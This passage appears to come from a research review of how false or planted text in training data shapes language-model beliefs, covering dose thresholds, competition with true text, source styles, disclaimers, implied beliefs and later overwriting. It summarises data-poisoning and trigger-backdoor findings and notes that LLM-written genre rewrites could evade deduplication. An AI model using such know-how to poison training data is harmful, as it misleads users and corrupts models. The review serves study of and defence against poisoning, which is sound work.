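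The theory describes an ideal learner, and the invented biographies were unusually uniform. Real claims differ in difficulty, so no single threshold applies to every claim in a web corpus. But the theory does give a reason to be careful with negative results from small models, because a larger model trained on the same text may still learn a rare false claim that a small one did not learn.

How much a model learns also depends on how many claims share a given amount of text. Gu and colleagues took a mixture from which a 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing and removed some of the people, which left more text about each of the others. With a quarter of the people kept, the model learned 24% of the original facts, nearly all of those still in the mixture. With 56% kept, it learned 40%, and with 62.5% kept, its accuracy was again close to zero. A model might likewise learn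 nothing from false text that covers many claims, but a good deal from the same amount of text about only a few.

### Count or share?

Souly and colleagues concluded that the number of planted documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each run. One hundred documents were not enough in any run, while 250 were enough at every model size. They tested a response to a trigger phrase, not a factual belief.

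The table shows the token share and spacing of 250 such documents (420,000 tokens in total) for training runs of different lengths. The last row is a hypothetical run about as long as Llama 3's.

| Training run | Training tokens | Token share of 250 documents | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |
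| Hypothetical large run | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 60 billion tokens |

Under the forgetting formula for OLMo-7B, a model would keep about 83% of the gain from one document until it sees the next in the first run, 50% in the second and 6% in the third. These figures are rough, because the formula comes from facts and from one model size. Still, they are a reason to doubt that 250 documents would be enough regardless of how long the run is.

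A nearly constant document count doesn't rule out a threshold in frequency. In the main experiments, the larger models also trained on proportionally more text. If the threshold frequency is inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.152, the extra text would nearly offset the lower threshold, and the required number of documents would fall by only about 37% between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An experiment that compares 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss that.

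Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of text for models of the same size, and their results don't fit a pure frequency threshold. For the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents were too few in 6 billion tokens. If the required number grew in proportion to the text, the model would have needed more than 400 documents in 24 billion tokens, but 250 were enough. The capacity argument may explain this. A trigger rule is simple to store and helps predict hundreds of tokens in every planted document, while a birthplace helps predict only a few, so the rule may be worth learning at a much lower frequency.

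Dilution does matter for inserted facts and passages. Wei and colleagues inserted the same number of copies into training runs of 100 and 500 billion tokens, where they made up 0.08% and 0.016% of the text. The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower on nearly every memorization test after the longer run. These results are better evidence about false claims than the trigger experiments, because the inserted biographies are the closest match to an uncontradicted claim.

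A model may need only a small number of copies. In the 100-billion-token run, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to identify missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, though accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is one every 6 billion, about 37 times rarer than the biographies that Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model failed to learn after 3,000 exposures. But the 8-billion-parameter model was over 100 times larger, and the power law they measured predicts that its threshold frequency would be more than 200 times lower.

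Experiments by Graf and colleagues on preferences without a trigger also support measuring planted text by its share of the training data. They planted text that favoured one of two entities and counted how often the trained model preferred it. In a 65-million-parameter model, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points at a token share of 0.001%, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%, so a hundred times as much planted text had about six times the effect. At a given share, the effect was roughly the same in pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, especially at the higher shares. If the count of planted documents alone mattered, models trained on more text should have shifted further, because a longer run at the same share contains more of them.

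Studies of general damage to a model also usually measure corruption as a share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared corrupted and clean models by their perplexity on clean text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share and the constants *C* and *a* both rose with model size. A standard smooth theory gives *a* = 2, so a tenth of the corruption does a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and the paper shows that exponents below 2 can arise when rare examples carry much of the information in the data. Very small shares would then do more damage than the smooth theory predicts. But perplexity averages over all the text, so it can't reveal whether a model has learned one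 particular claim.

The outcome may depend on the type of clean text as well as on the number and share of altered examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs with a constant 600 altered examples, in which adding clean examples could strengthen the planted persona. But when the clean examples were general instructions, the model almost never showed the persona.

### The same count against true text

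The number of false documents needed to teach a claim is less likely to stay constant as training data grows if other documents contradict the claim. Suppose that ordinary text contains 100 accurate documents on a topic per billion tokens. A run of 12 billion tokens then includes 1,200 of them, and a run of 260 billion includes 26,000. If each run also includes 250 false documents, they make up 17% of the documents on the topic in the small run and 1% in the large one. A model that copied these frequencies would have a log-likelihood margin of 1.6 in favour of the truth after the small run and 4.6 after the large one. To keep the false share at 17%, someone would have to plant about 5,400 documents in the large run. A larger model learns more from each false document, but it also learns more from each accurate one.

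The available experiments on contradicted facts don't settle this. With 500 false statements per capital, the two smallest models that Tian and Rizoiu trained often still preferred the true capital. With 1,000, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters chose the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct probes. The same number of statements was enough across a nearly hundredfold range of model sizes, which resembles the result for trigger phrases. But false statements made up a large part of the training text in these runs, and the comparison didn't test whether adding accurate text would weaken their effect. The counts also aren't comparable with those for trigger phrases, because each false statement was a single sentence, while the trigger documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

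## False statements in competition with true ones

A corpus that contains a false claim usually contains the true one as well, often many times over. In the simplest account, which one a model comes to prefer depends on the false claim's share of the text on that topic.

### The frequency-matching prediction

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the statements about a claim are false, that there is only one false answer, and that true and false statements have identical wording up to the answer. If the model gives the false answer a probability *p* and the true answer 1 − *p*, its average penalty is

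penalty = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model gives the false answer a probability equal to its topic share. Doubling the numbers of true and false statements doesn't change this optimum, though more text may bring the model closer to it.

The log-likelihood margin at the optimum is log((1 − *q*)/*q*), so the preferred answer flips when half the statements are false. What users see depends on how the software picks an answer. If it always picks the most likely one, the model never gives the false answer when 49% of the statements on the topic are false, and always gives it when 51% are. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, the false answer appears 49% and 51% of the time. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge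 Paradigms* (2025) describes both outcomes of training on contradictory text. Alber and colleagues sampled their medical passages, so harmful passages could become more common long before any preferred answer flipped.

The threshold of one half also applies only if the false statements all give the same answer. If they are spread evenly over *N* different false answers, the true answer stays the most likely until the false share exceeds *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 80% for four false answers.

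### Contradictory text without prior knowledge

The prediction holds up well in models with no earlier knowledge of the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on mathematics problems with correct and incorrect worked solutions. In one version, all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. When half the solutions were false, models with 418 million parameters or more assigned the correct solution 49.3% to 50.7% of the probability, so the true rule had no advantage over the false one. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov consistently replaced names, for example changing every "France" to "Japan".

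Krestnikov tested other shares only on the smallest model. It preferred the false solution in 53% of test pairs when half the solutions were false, 72% at a false share of 60%, 85% at 70% and 90% at 80%. A model that had learned the frequencies exactly would have preferred the false solution in every pair once the share passed 50%. The gradual rise suggests that this model learned them only roughly, with errors that differed from problem to problem.

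Random errors competed less well with correct solutions than consistent errors did. When each incorrect solution contained a random mistake, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, with the rest spread over all possible mistakes. When incorrect solutions outnumbered correct ones four to one, the correct solution got 36%, more than the 20% expected if the model matched the frequencies in its training data. One possible reason is that the model could compute the correct answer from the problem but couldn't predict which mistake would appear. Krestnikov tested this on larger models by letting a digit in the problem determine the mistake, and the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to 43–45%. Weaker learning of the arithmetic could also explain that drop. The one exception among consistent errors was a rule that altered only the first multiplication,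 which left the correct solution slightly ahead at 55.6%.

### Prior knowledge, learning rate and context

Most experiments on false facts start with a model that already gives the true answer. A simple calculation shows what this changes. Suppose that training adjusts only the margin *m* between the true and false answers. Each step then changes it by

change in *m* = learning rate × (*p* − *q*)

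where *p* is the current probability of the false answer. If the model knows the fact well, *p* is close to zero and the margin falls by about the learning rate times the false share. The time until the preferred answer flips is therefore roughly proportional to the starting margin, and shorter with a higher learning rate or a larger false share.

When the margin starts at 6, the true answer is about 400 times as likely as the false one. Text that is 60% false takes about twice as many steps to bring this margin to zero as text that is entirely false. At 50%, the margin approaches zero without crossing it. In this calculation, prior knowledge delays a flip to the false answer but can't prevent one if training on mostly false text continues long enough.

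Real models store many facts in the same parameters, so the calculation is only a guide. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, derive a similar equation for one layer of a model, in which the change is proportional to the learning rate and to the gap between the false answer and the layer's current output. They add that samples with the same error push in the same direction, while varied errors largely cancel out.

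How well a model knows a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appeared in pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall and that this relationship emerges early in training. In *NanoKnow* (2026), accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones, though the smallest model showed no such increase.

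A model's predictions can also differ from the overall share of false statements on a topic when true and false statements appear in different contexts. Suppose a topic is covered by equal numbers of forum posts and encyclopedia articles, and 90% of the posts and 10% of the articles are false. The overall share is 50%, but the best prediction is 90% false after text that looks like a forum post and 10% after text that looks like an encyclopedia. Dates can have a similar effect. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four models on facts that had changed over time. Adding a cue about the date made the newer answer more likely in all four. Without a date cue, the models still preferred the older answer in 4% to 10% of the cases where they had passed a check for knowledge of the newer fact.

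### Dose results from *Layer of Truth*

Churina and colleagues varied the topic share for facts that had probably appeared many times in the models' pretraining data. They paired the correct answer to each general-knowledge question with a plausible wrong one, which GPT-5 generated and the researchers checked. The pairs include cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal, and 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold. The training passages imitated social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing.

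The training runs used 52 of the dataset's 212 entities. The models were Qwen2.5 versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted about 12,000 steps of continual pretraining, with 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages false. The training text covered only facts about these entities, so if each training sequence held one passage, a model saw roughly 900 passages per fact, including about 90 false ones in the 10% runs.

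| Topic share of false text | False answers, all model sizes | Average margin at the end of the network, 3 billion parameters | Margin predicted by frequency matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 3 to 4 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The highest rate of false answers was about 64%, in the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's abstract reports a rate of over 55% for "moderate poisoning (50–100%)", but only the runs at 90% and 100% poisoning reached that rate. At 50%, the rate was roughly half as high.

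Answers that matched neither candidate stayed at about 25% to 35%, with a slight drop at the highest shares. Churina and colleagues conclude that the false text replaced one answer with another and did not make the models less certain. But this category is a poor measure of uncertainty, because it includes evasive and off-target answers, and because a model that gives "Paris" and "Marseille" equal probability would still write one of them.

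Without these ambiguous answers, the results are close to what frequency matching predicts if the models sampled their answers at random. At a 10% share, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false and 64% correct answers, so 11% of the answers that matched one of the two candidates were false. At 50%, the published ranges for all sizes imply a figure between 36% and 51%. If the models instead always gave their likeliest answer, a 10% share should have produced no false answers, and the 8% must come from particular facts for which the model came to favor the false answer, while for most facts it did not.

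The margins fit the predictions less well. At 10%, prior knowledge could explain why the true answer was further ahead than predicted. But at 50% and 90%, the average margins were further toward the false answer than predicted, and prior knowledge should have had the opposite effect. The averages may be misleading, since margins differed greatly between facts and a few extreme ones can shift the mean. Differences in wording between the true and false passages could also have contributed.

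### Why the flips look sudden

The models' abrupt switches to the false answer could come early in training. When all the text was false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, though its stated batch settings would allow up to a million. Some answers may have changed much earlier. After 100 steps on half-false text, or about eight passages per fact, the 3-billion-parameter model named the *Lusitania* as the supposedly unsinkable ship that sank in 1912, though it may have had that answer wrong before training.

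Churina and colleagues suggest that the false association stays latent until exposure passes a critical level. But a gradual change inside the model could also produce a sudden flip, because the preferred answer changes only when the margin crosses zero. In Tian and Rizoiu's runs with 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model's average margin fell from 16.4 to −0.30 per token on the capitals it failed. On the capitals it still passed, the margin fell by about as much but stayed just above zero. Many facts will flip at about the same time if their margins start out similar and fall at similar rates.

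### Late layers

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has 36 layers. Churina and colleagues looked for where the false answer takes over using the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the intermediate result after each layer. When at least half the text was false, the false answer gained its lead mainly in layers 25 to 36. For the cheetah question, the true answer was ahead until about layer 26, and its margin over the false answer then fell to about −11.5 at the last layer. For a few facts, the false answer took the lead much earlier. On the question about a striped relative of the horse, "okapi" overtook "zebra" by layer 9.

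The researchers then copied intermediate results from a clean version of the model into the corrupted one, a method called activation patching. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best in layers 29 to 36, and less well when the false preference was stronger.

These methods locate where the false answer becomes visible, which may not be where the model stores it. Averaged over all 52 questions, the middle layers did not clearly favour either answer, so a lead for either one could appear only in later layers. An intermediate result copied from near the end of the clean model already contains most of that model's finished answer, so patching should work best there.

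Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found a similar pattern when they trained four models on biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 each had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as a university, and another 1,000 each had only one. They also trained a second copy of each model without the contradicting biographies. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty about the answer rose at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. It then fell in the copy trained on contradictions but kept rising in the other. Patching a single attention layer changed GPT-2 XL's answer in less than a quarter of cases, and even less often for real entities, so no single layer appears to control the answer.

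### Common and rare facts

The prior-knowledge calculation predicts that rarely mentioned facts will flip first, because they start with smaller margins. The two studies that compare facts have conflicting results on this.

Peng and colleagues chose ten pairs of topics from the same field, one well known and one obscure, judging how well known each was by search frequency and Wikipedia page views. One pair was Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor, both chip makers. They collected real articles about each topic and changed the same detail in the same way throughout, such as Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990. They rewrote the texts in longer and shorter forms, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 250 of them. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

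After 200 false samples, the error rate on the altered details had risen by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. Obscure topics needed about 40% fewer samples to show the same increase in errors. The gap between well-known and obscure topics remained when the researchers mixed in 49 or 99 parts of ordinary Wikipedia text for each part of false text, which reduced the false samples to 1–2% of the training data. The added text was unrelated to the altered facts, so the false share of the text on each topic stayed at or near 100%, and the false statements competed almost entirely with what the model had learned before.

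Peng and colleagues offer two explanations. Frequent training on a well-known fact may leave several copies of it in the parameters, so that some survive the false text. Well-known topics also have many links to related ones, which may help the model recover the true answer. To support the first explanation, they found that pruned and distilled models, which have fewer spare parameters, were more easily corrupted. This evidence is indirect, since compression also changes a model in other ways. The study's two comparison datasets also contained altered facts, so they can't show how much of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. A matched control with true statements would be useful, because any further training might disturb weakly stored facts more than strongly stored ones.

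Churina and colleagues report the opposite pattern. In their runs, common and concrete facts shifted more toward the false answer than specialised or time-specific ones did. But they didn't measure how often each fact occurs in training data, and their results by question only weakly support the claim. The cheetah and hockey puck questions both concern common, concrete facts, yet the cheetah question is listed among the most reliable in every run and the hockey puck question among the least reliable in most runs.

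The two findings may also be compatible, because Churina and colleagues measured margins and Peng and colleagues measured error rates. If false text lowers the margin of a common fact from 12 to 1 and that of a rare fact from 3 to −1, the common fact's margin falls further, but the model gets only the rare fact wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because Churina and colleagues describe the margins of common facts as more negative, not just as having fallen further.

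The amount of false text could explain the rest. Peng and colleagues used at most 250 samples and trained only a small set of parameters, so they mainly measured how quickly false answers replace true ones. In its runs on all-false text, *Layer of Truth* used several hundred false passages per fact, enough to overcome most prior knowledge. The final margin may then depend more on how easily the model learns the false answer, and familiar alternatives such as "tiger" or "ball" could be easier to learn. The range of facts also differed. Most questions in *Layer of Truth* come from general-knowledge norms, so even the harder ones may be better known than Lattice Semiconductor's founding date.

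Experiments with false text in the prompt, which don't change the model's parameters, partly support both sides. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found they tended to keep the memorised answer more often for frequently mentioned subjects, as Peng and colleagues' results suggest. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that false context overturned unchanging facts more easily than regularly changing ones, which resembles the stability of time-specific facts in *Layer of Truth*. Overall, the evidence that rare facts give way to smaller doses is stronger, because Peng and colleagues at least measured popularity and compared topics within the same field.

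### Model size

Larger models have no consistent advantage. Krestnikov found almost no difference between small and large models trained from scratch on equal shares of true and consistently false text. In *Layer of Truth*, models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters also gave false answers at similar rates.

Larger models did resist false claims better in Peng and colleagues' experiments, which used smaller doses and models with more prior knowledge. On well-known topics, 200 false samples raised the error rate of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 37% more than that of models with 70 or 72 billion. On obscure topics, the rise was 64% greater. *Memory vs. Context?* likewise found that larger models tended to keep their memorised answers when the prompt contradicted them.

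Studies of other kinds of false or harmful training data are less encouraging. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 examples were enough to make a model treat "this talentless actor" as praise, and in some settings larger models changed faster. *PoisonBench*, which corrupted the preference data used in post-training, tested 22 models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant and that the effect differed between model families.

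A larger model usually starts with a larger margin in favour of the truth, but it also learns more from each false statement. The starting margin can decide the result when there are few false statements. It matters much less after hundreds of false statements about the same fact, which would explain why model size made so little difference to the direct probes in Tian and Rizoiu's runs with 1,000 false statements per capital.

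## How the wording and source of a false claim change its effect

Two corpora with the same number of false tokens about a topic can affect a model differently. One may repeat a single article, while the other contains the same claim in news reports, forum posts and textbooks. False text may also come from a source that is usually wrong, include a warning, or imply a claim without stating it. Some experiments on these differences use invented people or true documents, but their results should largely apply to false claims.

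### Copies, paraphrases and rewrites

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that replies in German. They then named a chatbot, asked a question, and checked whether the model answered as that chatbot would. It did so in 17% of cases after training on 300 paraphrases of each description, but in at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies, which was not clearly better than the 2% before training.

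Training on copies of a statement also makes the result depend more on how strictly researchers score the answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on a statement repeated in two formats scored 26 to 28 points higher under a lenient rule than under a strict one. The gap was 3 to 4 points for models trained on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications instead.

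In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested changes in format as well as wording. They trained OLMo-2 models further on 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, using either the original documents, paraphrases, or new versions written as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. They kept the number of tokens the same in each case. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, in a setting close to its original pretraining.

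| Training text | Factual questions correct | Inference questions correct | Log probability of the exact factual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and new versions | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| New versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

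The new versions contained the tested phrases less often than the originals, so extra repetition can't explain the gain. They also worked when a weaker model wrote them. The advantage grew with model size and was small at 1 billion parameters. The last row matters for measuring adopted falsehoods because the text that taught the most, as measured by multiple choice, did worst among the trained models on the probability of the exact wording.

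Paraphrases alone added almost nothing here. Lee and colleagues found that they help only when each training step covers a small amount of text.

Someone who wants to spread a false claim can cheaply use a language model to rewrite one article in many genres. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents from a corpus, would catch identical copies but might miss the rewrites.

### Sources and styles

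If half the statements about a claim are false, frequency matching predicts no preference for either answer, but the style of the statements can create one. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style conflicted with five in another. The model gave details from newspaper-style texts a higher probability than details from novel-style texts in 63.9% of tests, and favored details from texts with normal spelling over those from texts with poor spelling in 59.5%.

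When the test sentences imitated a novel, the average preference for newspapers was about the same, at 64.8%. But the preference fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for university subjects. The wording of the test therefore greatly affects the results for individual facts, even where it hardly changes the average.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour styles whose content usually agrees with the rest of the training data. They tested this with invented newspapers. When other training text supported one group of newspapers more often, the model also came to prefer that group's claims about people for whom there was no supporting text.

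In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used meaningless labels to remove any effect of style. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions and on questions and answers. Each definition began with one of two labels, both random strings, and linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. The questions and answers gave facts about each alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the first label always matched these facts, and definitions with the second never did.

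In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable string and some with the other, but no questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded treating the strings differently. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and shrank as the researchers used more examples per training step.

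The researchers tentatively explain this by the direction in which each training example moves the model's parameters. During the first stage, learning a reliable definition also helps the model predict answers about that alias, while learning an unreliable one makes those predictions worse. The model may therefore reach a state in which learning any new text with the reliable string also shifts related answers. Measurements showed that definitions and answers moved the parameters in more similar directions for the reliable string. It is still unclear why, when asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one.

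Berglund and colleagues found a larger effect when the training text included two invented news sources that contradicted each other about every chatbot. The rest of the training text agreed with one source for 100%, 90% or 75% of the chatbots it covered. For chatbots covered only by the two sources, the model repeated the more reliable source's description in 98%, 100% and 92% of cases, respectively. A model that only matched frequencies would have repeated each source half the time, because both sources described every chatbot. The test measured whether the model recalled the description, and early attempts to test whether it would also act on it were inconclusive.

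Source labels can also affect real pretraining. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with detailed information, such as a web address, before each document needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarser labels brought no comparable speed-up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that training on seven parts junk text to one part useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that putting a fixed string in front of the useful documents improved answers about them. None of these results measures belief in false claims, but they make it more plausible that models learn to discount poor sources during pretraining.

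### Claims labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested how warnings affect belief in false claims. They trained models on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, a method called synthetic document finetuning, and put a disclaimer at the top of every document. A short disclaimer stated that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also listed the false parts. Both reduced belief in claims that flatly contradict well-known facts but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims. Labeling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" worked no better.

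When the researchers asked models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false, but training on the documents still changed the models' answers.

Telling the model to pretend the facts were true worked better. The model trained on chats whose opening instructions called the facts false and told it to act as if they were true. When later tested without those instructions, it no longer showed the belief. The same approach was only partly effective with ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats taught the model a role without changing its normal answers.

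Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested warnings on insecure code. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote insecure code in 16.7% of tests before fine-tuning. The rate was 83.3% after training on unmarked insecure examples and 76.7% after training on examples marked "do not use". Prose descriptions of the flaws, without code, raised the rate to 33.3%, and indirect references in fiction or news raised it to 23.3%.

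These rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each may be based on as few as 30 outputs. If so, the data don't rule out that the warnings lowered the rate by as much as 27 points. The model trained on examples with warnings also reproduced the warning every time. For a factual claim, the equivalent output would be "it is false that vaccines cause autism", which is correct. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to produce content it has seen only with warnings, but not that it would believe a claim it had seen only with warnings.

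Plain negation seems to have some effect. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the two random strings with "is" and "is not". When asked who an alias referred to, models were more likely to name the person in the statement if it used "is" than if it used "is not". Their answers to questions about that person's country and other attributes showed no such difference.

The disclaimer results are weak evidence that debunking spreads a myth, because a debunking article, unlike a false article with a disclaimer, usually states the correct fact and argues against the false one throughout. The medical claims that Jia and colleagues studied suggest the opposite, since models gave more false answers when a larger share of the documents that took a side supported the claim. That is a correlation, so a controlled comparison of assertions with real debunking articles would be more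 informative.

### Claims that the text only implies

A model can also pick up a belief from text that almost never states it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took six beliefs about the self from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. Three were negative (worthless, unlovable and incapable) and three were their opposites. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 short reactions to everyday events, at most 1.2% of which contained a word naming the belief. The researchers then used ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each model on each set of reactions.

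Clinicians wrote the test questionnaire. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one per belief, and the model's choice was the reply with the highest log probability per token. The main analysis covered five kinds of question absent from the training prompts, such as why an event happened or what the model would do next. The share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from the 16.7% expected by chance by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

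Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not reproduce the shift. To check whether a few revealing sentences caused the shift, the researchers trained one model on only the half of the sentences that revealed the belief least. The total effect was 4.3 points smaller than with the more revealing half, but it spread to the other kinds of question in about the same proportion.

On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to seem incapable also chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to seem capable.

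Like disclaimers, framing weakened the effect but did not remove it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

Part of the shift may be a preference for certain replies in any situation. After Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score in a neutral context, only 6.1 points of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B remained, and that remainder wasn't specific to the trained belief. The training text also covered only one belief, and mixing in replies from another weakened the result. Unlike a false claim about vaccines, a belief such as "I am incapable" has no clear true answer to compete with.

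The evidence for factual claims is thinner. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier work in which models inferred a hidden value from hints scattered across their training data. But when Berglund and colleagues asked models to combine facts from two documents, the best model succeeded only 9% of the time. The wording of a single sentence may have a stronger effect than hints spread across documents. Tian and Rizoiu found that misleading phrasing in posts about Australian bushfires made models assert arrests even when the number in the text stayed at 24.

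### When disbelief improves prediction

Disbelief reduces the training penalty only if the model can tell from the context which statements will be false.

Suppose 10% of the statements on a topic are false, and all the false ones carry a warning. If the model ignores the warnings, its best option is to give the false answer a probability of 0.1 everywhere, for an average penalty of 0.33. If it gives the false answer a probability near 1 after a warning and near 0 elsewhere, the penalty is close to zero. Training therefore favours a model that uses the warnings.

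Without the true statements, a model gains no advantage from giving the false answer only after a warning. All the remaining statements are false and carry a warning, so a model that gives the false answer everywhere predicts them equally well. The disclaimer experiment resembles this case, because every document about the claim was false and had a disclaimer. The disclaimers may have helped with blatantly false claims because they made that text much less surprising to the model, and less surprising text changes the parameters less.

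Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a reliable signal can make a model act on false facts it was not trained on. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact, and mixed in true facts and ordinary tasks. When the tag stated a new false fact, the model acted on it in up to 86% of simple tests. It was still better at telling real things from invented ones than models trained on a single false fact without a tag.

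The same explanation fits implied claims. One shared belief can help a model predict hundreds of different reactions, so adopting it may lower the training loss more efficiently than memorising each reaction.

False text on the open web rarely comes with a consistent warning, and the cues that do exist can mislead. Models have learned to favour polished newspaper prose, which can also contain false claims. They also learn how reliable a source is from how well it agrees with other text, but agreement doesn't guarantee truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widely repeated conspiracy theories could support one another in this way.

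### Counting a dose

A count of sentences that state a false claim can be too high because it includes refutations that quote the claim, or too low because it misses documents that only imply it. In a hypothetical corpus of 600 documents, 100 assert a claim, 100 quote and refute it, 100 imply it without stating it, and 300 give the correct fact without mentioning it. A search for the false sentence finds 200 documents, or 33%. The corpus also has 200 documents that support the claim, but the search finds only the 100 that assert it.

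The error shows up when someone filters the corpus. Deleting every document that contains the false sentence leaves 400 documents on the topic, and 100 of them (25%) imply the claim without stating it. Deleting only the documents that assert the claim leaves the same 100 among 500 (20%), because the refutations, which also contain the sentence, stay in.

Even the second count treats every document as equally influential. Disclaimers can fail to cancel a claim, so documents labelled as false may still belong in the dose. No experiment gives a general weight for these documents, for implied claims, or for rewrites in different genres. For now, a dose is easier to interpret if researchers report assertions, implications and refutations separately, along with the number of distinct wordings and document types.

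## Whether later correct data overwrites an earlier falsehood

Developers usually keep training a model after it has seen a false claim, and the effect on the model's belief depends on the later data. Text on other subjects can erase the falsehood, but this takes a long time and may not work if the model saw the claim many times. True statements of the same fact restore the correct answer quickly, sometimes with side effects. Post-training on example conversations seems to leave most planted beliefs in place.

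### Text on other subjects

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, measured how long models retain text they have seen only a few times. They trained four open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. For one copy of each model, the first 2 billion tokens also included each test item from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks) five times. These copies' test scores jumped at first, but by the end of the run their lead over copies trained without the test items had shrunk almost to zero.

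A model can forget even text it has seen many times. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model on some test questions up to 144 times. After another 12.5 billion tokens of new text, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. But when the later text was the same 100 million tokens repeated, the model kept part of its advantage.

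Tian and Rizoiu got the opposite result with false capitals. They took three Qwen2.5-1.5B models from their runs with 1,000 false and 465 true statements per capital, and trained them for another 2,048 steps on 120 geography statements that left out the target countries. The models began their answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 after it, and the number rose in all three runs.

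| | Test items | False capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier exposures | 5 per item | 3,000 false statements per capital |
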